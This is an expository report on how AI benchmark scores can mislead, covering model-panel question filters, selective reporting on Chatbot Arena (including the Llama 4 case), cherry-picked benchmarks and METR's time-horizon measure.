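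Keeping the questions that a panel of models failed can lower the scores of related models outside the panel. Li compared panels in which four of the eight members came from one line with panels in which only one did. On the questions kept by the panels with four, models from that line that were not on the panel scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was clear for six of the seven lines, at between 0.3 and 1.0 points. Only Qwen had enough models for a test with 16 panel members, and its effect was no longer clear at that size.

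These penalties are much smaller than the 32-point gap in the invented example, where the selection depended on one model's failures and the other model's strengths were unrelated to its own. In practice, the selection depends on several models, and models find many of the same questions hard. However, Li's panels were random, while benchmark builders choose theirs, often from the strongest models of a few companies. HLE's rule is also stricter than the ones Li tested, because a single correct answer can be enough to exclude a question.

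### MMLU-Pro and three coding subsets

Four of the eight models on the panel behind MMLU-Pro belonged to the Llama-2 line. The panel's votes are not public, but Li matched question text to find 6,580 original MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro, and had stored MMLU results for five of the panel models. These five scored 1.7 points lower on the kept questions than expected from their overall scores and the results of similar models outside the panel. Llama-2-13B scored 5.4 points lower than expected and Llama-2-7B 2.0 points lower, while Yi-6B scored 1.1 points higher.

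MMLU-Pro also expands the questions from four answer options to as many as ten. The panel models' average penalty on these final versions was 1.6 points. But 14% of comparable groups of systems that had not voted showed a penalty at least as large, so this is weak evidence of harm to the panel models.

Li then counted how many pairs of systems switch order between the full set and the kept set. The table's fourth column gives the range of this count for random subsets of the same size. An established reversal is a pair in which one system clearly leads on the full set and the other clearly leads on the kept set, after allowing for the number of pairs tested.

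| Kept set | How builders chose it | Pairs that switch | Random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Rules about scope | 4 of 276 | 1–9 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Human review | 2 of 276 | 0–6 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Mainly difficulty for models | 935 of 11,628 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions in MMLU-Pro | Panel filter, then expert review | 261 of 2,775 | 16–39 | 0 |

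Models switch order no more often on the three coding subsets than on random subsets. Only BigCodeBench-Hard's tasks were chosen using models' results, so the other two subsets are useful mainly for comparison. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, and a score near 30% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so moderate reversals could easily go undetected.

The MMLU questions stand out because they produced at least six times as many switches as random subsets did. Most of these switches involve systems that scored near chance. The 31 systems that scored below 40% on the full MMLU and were not related to the panel scored between 24% and 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order on those questions is weak evidence of ability. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs switched, which is within the range for random subsets.

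The clearest reversals appeared when Li added 79 systems that other developers had derived from the panel models. In all 36 established reversals, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. Difficulty alone does not seem to explain this. Llama-2-7B descendants switched order with unrelated systems in 315 of 770 pairs on the kept set, but in only 34 to 44 on random subsets of questions. Li had matched those subsets to the kept set on subject, estimated difficulty and position of the correct answer. However, the matched subsets were still slightly easier, and nobody outside the project can tell which questions the panel removed and which the expert reviewers removed. The pattern is consistent with a penalty for systems derived from the panel models, but it does not prove that the panel's votes caused it.

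### A legal exam filtered against one model

Test builders also use models to remove multiple-choice questions whose wrong options sound so implausible that a model can pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to filter such questions out of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges.

Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four answer options for each question in eight random orders, with the question itself hidden. Haiku picked the right option 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to do that on less than one. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

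On the questions the filter kept, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden. This is below chance because the filter had kept questions on which Haiku preferred a wrong option. GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%.

A model can earn part of its score in such a test by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions and scored 29%, because A was correct on 29% of them. Ovcharov therefore subtracted the score that each model's position preference would earn by itself. This left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 1.5 for the ten other models outside the filter. Among five more models that Ovcharov tested in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 24.0 points left and GPT-5.4 had 10.5, so the problem was not limited to one model or company.

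The exam has been public since July 2024, so the newer models might have memorised it. Ovcharov tested this by asking models to reproduce a hidden wrong option, which they could not work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but was no better at guessing the answers to those questions than to others. Memorisation does not appear to explain the result, but confirming this would require an equally strong model trained before the exam was published, which Ovcharov did not have.

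The filter did remove flawed questions. On a sample of the rejected questions, GPT-5.6 scored 79% with the question hidden, and almost every other model also scored far above chance. But the filter found only the flaws that Haiku could exploit. A filter with several strong models would probably catch more flaws but also reject more questions, and later models might still find others. Writing the options differently worked better in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams. Its options merely refer to numbered statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 scored 23% when it could not see those statements.

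### Do filtered benchmarks exaggerate later progress?

If a filter removes the questions that today's models can answer, later models may seem to improve enormously. The filter exaggerates the improvement only if it lowers today's models' scores by more than it lowers later models' scores, and nothing else about it holds the later models' scores down.

The filter lowers initial scores. Phan and colleagues describe the low first scores on HLE as "partially by design". Those scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. Models' answers vary from run to run, so the models could score above zero even on questions that models had already failed. Phan and colleagues warn against reading small rises near zero as progress.

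Testing only on questions that an old model failed makes a new model's measured gain larger, even if the old model fails the same questions every time. Suppose an old model always solves the same 800 of 1,000 questions, and a new model solves those and 100 more. The score rises from 80% to 90% on the full set, but from 0% to 50% on the 200 questions that the old model failed. Both figures are correct, and the second is misleading only if someone presents it as progress on the full set.

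This stretching was milder on the legal exam. With the questions visible, Haiku scored 57.5% on a sample of the kept questions and 80.5% on the rejected ones, while GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both. GPT-5.6 led by 38 points on the kept questions, compared with about 31 on the whole exam. Several models that weren't used to filter the questions had an even larger gap than Haiku between rejected and kept questions, so GPT-5.6's lead grew mostly because the filter removed easy questions, not because it penalized Haiku in particular.

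A new model benefits from the filter only if its weaknesses differ from the panel's, in which case it gains some advantage without being any better. In Li's experiments, models that had not voted had an advantage of about 4 to 6 points with eight-model panels when the stored votes were also used as the scores, and a little over 1 point when the models answered in another format. Advantages of that size can explain small gains on a filtered benchmark, but not large ones.

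Phan and colleagues tested additional models on HLE after collecting the questions, and no model in their results scored above 13.4%. Models of that period therefore gained at most a few points from having different weaknesses from the models used to select the questions. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 47.3% on 202 HLE physics questions. The comparison is rough, because this was one subject and the model could use tools, but a selection effect of a few points cannot explain a rise of that size.

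The argument's weakest assumption is that nothing holds later scores down. A filter that keeps the questions a panel of models failed also keeps faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question is likely to stay. Suppose 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the filter keeps all 30 of these but only a tenth of the 970 sound ones. Faulty questions then make up 30 of the 127 in the benchmark, or 24%, and models can't earn those points by improving.

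In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs. They found a faulty question or answer key in 86 cases, a grading mistake in 4 and a real error by the model in only 8. Removing those 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

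This corrected score has its own selection effect, which favours GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicists checked only questions that the model had failed, so any faulty question it had "passed" stayed in. Removing questions that a model nearly always fails raises its score whether or not they are faulty. It may also favour that model over its rivals, which is the opposite of a panel filter's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, though noise could produce a change of that size on the remaining 116 questions.

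A second audit in the same study avoids this problem because the experts reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Faulty questions can therefore hide a great deal of ability, even when measured across a whole benchmark. It is unknown how many of HLE's faults its filter caused, because Ansari and colleagues also found many faults in benchmarks drawn from textbooks and existing exams.

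On this evidence, a filtered benchmark is likely to exaggerate progress soon after its release, when scores are near zero and a few points gained by luck make a large difference. Later it may understate progress, because the best models have few sound questions left to solve. Builders can reduce this understatement by checking the questions that no model solves. For *LIME* (2024), a benchmark of questions about images, GPT-4V reviewed every question that all ten panel models had failed, and people then checked those it judged sound.

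The earlier problem is harder for users to correct, because they rarely know how the panel voted. Li recommends that builders publish the panel's members, the voting rule and each model's votes, and that they report results for panel models and their relatives separately from those for other models. Builders could also save the questions they discard and test new models on a random sample of them. Combining those scores with the scores on the kept questions would give an estimate of progress on the whole pool.

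## Publishing only the best results

Selective reporting means deciding which results to publish after seeing them. Each published number can be correct while the results together make a model look better than it is. A developer can test several variants of a model and publish only the best score, or run many benchmarks and publish only the ones on which the model did well. The developer can also compare the model with weak rivals, or under settings that favor it.

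### The best of several equal variants

A measured score is the true score plus noise. Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The highest score will then be too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of variants.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the highest score, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
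| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

In an arena, the standard error of a rating after n votes is about 347/√n Elo points, assuming evenly matched models and no ties. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000.

A 13-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only 52%, but 13 points can change a model's rank near the top of a leaderboard. When Hays and colleagues wrote, only about 56 points separated Arena's first-ranked model from the 20th. If the models in between were evenly spaced, gaining 13 points would move a model up about four places.

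### When the variants really differ

Variants usually differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer also tends to pick a better model. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points for the variants' true ratings and 6 for the noise. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the top scorer among 27 variants is rated about 20 points above the average variant. On average, 8²/(8² + 6²), or 64%, of this lead is real. Users get a model about 13 points better than the average variant, with a published rating about 7 points too high.

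New votes correct the error because the developer didn't use them to choose which variant to release. Once the released variant has as many new votes as old ones, the excess falls from about 7 points to 3.6. The real gain of 13 points remains, but only if the developer releases the variant it tested.

### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its entry on Chatbot Arena was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Willison (2025) quotes the arena's statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version as a separate entry.

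Meta may also have combined results from several models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

A table that reports the best score on each task from several variants may not describe any existing model. If one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, the table shows 80 on both, although each variant averages 70. LeCun's quoted remark gives no figures, so it does not show how much the practice raised Llama 4's results.

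### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined how developers used Chatbot Arena, drawing on several sources that covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified private variants by collecting 5,864 Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the arena's separate leaderboard for images. These counts depend on the models' own answers, and 14 private models remained unidentified. Meta was also preparing to release Llama 4 during this period, so the counts may exaggerate how much it usually tests compared with others.

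Singh and colleagues object that the arena let a few favoured developers test many variants and withdraw the weaker ones without publishing their scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It adds that LMArena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promises that a future version of the policy will explicitly allow everyone to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

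The operators first responded publicly that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because a developer can still use the private scores to decide which model to release. The operators regard that as a benefit, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. As the earlier example shows, choosing a model this way can produce both a better model and an inflated score.

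### How large was the advantage?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have an average rating of 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of the results, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their description of the simulation. These gains imply that the variants' measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. Both are far above the 6 points of noise expected after 3,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from assumed differences between the variants.

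LMArena, which operates the arena, made the same objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*. In its own simulation, based on real arena data, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the simple formula gives. LMArena's estimate is the better one for the effect of luck alone, but it does not cover the real advantage that a developer with 27 attempts has over one with a single attempt. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a model family that was weaker on average overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several variants and choose the best.

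"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on the live arena, in which two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The arena's operators replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. With two copies and a standard error of about 11 points for each rating, the average gain is 6 points.

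The researchers then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as extremes, which makes the gap harder to interpret.

### Unequal exposure and training data

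A model that appears in more battles gets a more precise rating, though not necessarily a higher one. Its developer also receives more user prompts, which can help in training.

For each developer, Singh and colleagues measured the largest share of a day's battles in which any one of its models appeared. This share was 34% for Google and OpenAI but 3.3% for the small company Reka. Each daily share was estimated from only 100 to about 200 sampled battles, so taking the maximum exaggerates the shares somewhat, for the same reason that the best of several scores is too high. But chance could not plausibly explain a tenfold gap.

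Part of the gap was deliberate. The operators say they show the best models more often to improve users' experience. Under the LMArena rules of May 2025, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, while models in the top ten had a weight of 3 and most others 1. Large companies benefit from such rules because they release many models and often have several near the top.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The arena's operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. They put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about what counts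 as open.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Retirement can distort a ranking if the prompts change afterwards, because a retired model's results reflect only the earlier prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one midway through such a change altered the final ranking.

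To measure the value of arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the final training mix. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
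| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. The arena's operators reply that this gain does not apply to the arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters. The paper defends using Arena-Hard on the grounds that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on prompts similar to the test's.

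The experiment shows that arena data can greatly improve results on arena-style prompts without improving MMLU scores. Recent prompts may be especially useful, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January 2025.

### What the arena's rules are now

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the scores of all variants and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. The arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw them.

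Other rules have become stricter. In May 2025, the arena began marking a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, which labels the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, the inflation shrinks gradually as new votes accumulate.

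The policy also addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. The arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights battles when calculating scores to offset unequal sampling.

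### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A developer with only one model can still choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose five models are equally good, and each is equally likely to lead on any of ten unrelated benchmarks. A given model then has an 89% chance of leading on at least one benchmark and a 62% chance of leading on at least two, so almost every developer could truthfully announce a first place.

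*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately useless method for classifying time series, which deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beat the standard one on each of 20 hand-picked datasets, but results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea.

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the same effect for methods that researchers use. They ranked 13 forecasting methods on many possible subsets of standard datasets. With a suitable choice of four datasets for each method, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Most of the papers that introduced these methods used three to six datasets.

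Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three if the six were chosen to favor them. One method, TCN, could come first on a chosen set of six, although its rank on single datasets ranged from 1st to 13th. These figures don't measure how often researchers have actually chosen datasets this way.

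Language-model developers choose which benchmark results to announce at a launch, and *GardenBench* (2026) warns that this lets them leave weaker results undisclosed. Their announcements differ in the benchmarks they include. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian developers' models had their strongest results on these two tests. An innocent explanation is that both tests have become too easy for the best models, but the missing scores still prevent a direct comparison on the tests that the Indian developers emphasised.

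Using only benchmarks that more than one developer reports limits a single developer's influence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in the headline tables of five releases, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, and kept only those that at least two releases cited. This removes benchmarks that only one developer chose, but it can still leave in benchmarks that make several developers' models look better than they are.

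*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the best evidence against widespread distortion. It estimates models' capabilities twice, once from 9 benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported and once from 10 that they had not. If laboratories reported only flattering benchmarks, or trained their models for the benchmarks they reported, their models should look better on the first set. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant.

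The test has limited power with so few benchmarks. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any leading laboratory had ever published a score on it, so it could easily miss a company that omits its own bad result on a popular benchmark. Because the method estimates difficulty from the same scores, an advantage shared by all models would make the benchmark look easier.

### Choosing the rivals and the settings

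Even on a fixed benchmark, a developer can raise its model's relative score by tuning it more carefully than the models it is compared with. Suppose two models are equally good, and each model's score varies across prompts and other settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer reports the best of five settings for its own model and a single result for the other, its model leads by 2.3 points on average.

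Running every model under the same conditions would remove much of this advantage, but developers rarely report doing so. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found only 8 in which the developers reran the rival models under one setup. Language models classified the reports, and a script checked that the passages they quoted appeared in the reports. Shared conditions are not a complete remedy, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

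A new method can also lead a table just because a strong competitor is missing. Roque and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a one-layer linear model beat elaborate Transformer models at forecasting on several datasets. Before that comparison, the Transformers' complexity had seemed worthwhile because they had beaten other methods.

Readers often cannot check whether the settings were fair. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic information needed to repeat these tests, such as the limit on answer length, and the outside testers supplied 16.6% of it on average.

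Results from different organisations also often disagree. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%. This does not prove that developers inflate their results, since the comparison ignores sampling noise and the organisations may have had good reasons to use different settings.

### Preregistration and independent testing

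Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before seeing its results. For a model launch, the developer would name the exact model version, benchmarks, rival models and settings in advance, and commit to publishing every result. It could then no longer drop a benchmark because its model did badly. It could still choose benchmarks it expects to suit the model, so a fixed suite that someone else chooses for all developers gives stronger protection.

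A developer with several variants can choose the best one using one set of questions and report its score on a different set. Best-of-N selection doesn't inflate the second score, however many variants were compared, as long as the developer reports that score whatever it is. Preregistration appears to be rare. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, although some plans may exist that nobody entered.

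Independent testers can choose the benchmarks themselves and run every model under the same settings. But few results can be checked against a second source. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Developers were the only source more often for tests of agents (15.1%) than for safety tests (0.8%).

A test's independence also depends on who pays for it and controls it. In late 2024, OpenAI promoted its o3 model with results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation under an agreement that kept the partnership secret until o3's release, and had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems.

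Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies whose models it ranked, but those companies could still choose which of their private scores to publish. Outside testing prevents selective reporting only if developers cannot withdraw a result after seeing it. Arena applies this rule to public models, whose tests continue until the score is published, but not to unreleased models.

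## Whether the tasks match the work a claim is about

A developer can publish all its results and still have tested the wrong tasks. A law firm, for example, cannot tell how well a model drafts contracts from the model's scores on programming puzzles.

### Representative suites and reweighting

A representative suite is a set of tasks whose plain average score differs from the average over the target population only by sampling noise. Drawing tasks at random from the population would produce one, but nobody has a list of all the work that people do. Builders can settle for a distribution-matched benchmark. They sort the work into types, estimate each type's share, and include tasks in the same proportions. The benchmark then matches real work only in its mix of those types. If it has the right share of spreadsheet tasks but its spreadsheets are tidier than those in real offices, the score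 will probably still be too high.

If a benchmark has the wrong mix, evaluators can correct the score by reweighting:

estimated real-world score = sum over task types of (real-world share × score on that type).

Suppose an office wants to choose between two models using a benchmark of 500 tasks.

| Task type | Tasks in the benchmark | Share of the office's work | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
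| Programming | 400 | 20% | 85% | 75% |
| Documents | 80 | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Spreadsheets | 20 | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| **Plain average** | | | **79.2%** | **72.6%** |
| **Reweighted average** | | | **57%** | **63%** |

Model X leads on the benchmark, but Model Y is the better choice for this office. The correction makes the estimate noisier because 20 spreadsheet tasks now carry 40% of the weight. The standard error of X's score rises from 1.7 points to 4.9, so the office should test the models on more spreadsheet tasks before relying on a 6-point lead.

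As with the excluded tasks in the first section, reweighting can't make up for a type of task that the benchmark never tested. Suppose meetings with clients take up 30% of the office's work, and the other 70% divides as in the table. X's real-world score is then 0.7 × 57% plus 0.3 times its unknown score on meetings, so it could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Evaluators who leave out the meetings and report 57% are assuming that X does as well in meetings as in the rest of the work.

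### How a time horizon depends on its tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

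Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give an exact definition. Start with a distribution of tasks, and let p(t) be an AI's average chance of success on those tasks in it that take people time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the t at which it equals 0.8. METR estimates p(t) with a logistic curve:

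log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The number α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

p(t) is an average over a distribution of tasks, so the same AI has a different horizon on a different distribution. Suppose an AI solves 80% of one-hour programming tasks and 20% of one-hour design tasks, and its odds of success on each type halve whenever the length doubles. Its horizon is then 4 hours on programming, 15 minutes on design and 1 hour on an even mix of the two.

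Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, even in METR's own data. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated attempts by AI and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. If task length alone determined an AI's chance of success, the figure would have been about 60%. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks of a given length METR happened to include.

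For the same reason, the curve does not show whether an AI becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Some analysts have read its shape as evidence that the risk falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves are also compatible with a constant or rising risk, because they compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Zhao instead lengthened the same artificial tasks in four experiments with two open models, and accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared fell each time.

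### The 228 tasks and ordinary work

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the suite of tasks METR has used for its estimates since January 2026. The 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI might have to write a function or train a classifier, and a program then scores the result.

METR calls these tasks "cleaner" than real work. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR's original study found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

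The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It compares these people to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon usually corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work.

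METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are rarest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more have measured times.

Changing the suite's tasks has changed the results considerably. The first version had 170 tasks, and in January 2026 METR added 73 and removed 15. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because older models moved down and newer ones moved up, progress also looked faster. The estimated doubling time of the best models' horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

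METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks, so the estimates should have agreed more closely.

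### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time for tasks shorter than 2 minutes and longer than 30 minutes, but hardly at all for tasks in between.

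On such a plateau, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose two-minute tasks have a difficulty of 5.0 and half-hour tasks 5.2. An AI whose ability rises from 5.0 to 5.2 would then have a horizon 15 times longer. Another 15-fold increase, from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours, would require a much larger gain. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore do not always represent equal gains in ability.

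The flexible curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The reanalysis therefore changes how to read one part of the chart but leaves the overall trend intact.

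Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and do not test this. The plateau may also be specific to these 228 tasks. They warn that longer tasks could bring further plateaus or steep stretches that a straight line would hide.

### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

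METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and their time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

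Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are direct evidence that a work-week horizon on checkable tasks does not extend to work that needs judgement, though two tasks cannot represent all such work.

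Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have deliberately trained for these fields, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale, both at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. But they were extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured on METR's tasks, so some of the gap could come from the extrapolation and not from messier work.

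Even an accurate horizon does not show what share of a job an AI can do, because that depends on how long the job's tasks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) converts METR's trend into a share of AI research tasks by assuming that the lengths of these tasks have a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of tasks longer than t falls in proportion to a power of t. If the share falls as t^(−0.5), doubling the horizon removes 29% of the tasks that were still too long for the AI, but if it falls as t^(−0.2), doubling removes only 13%. The conversion also assumes that research tasks are no harder for an AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

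### Developers who withheld tasks

Participants can also make a set of tasks unrepresentative. METR has run two trials of how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source programmers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports these results, where a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

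| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial found that AI slowed developers down. In the second, both groups were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero.

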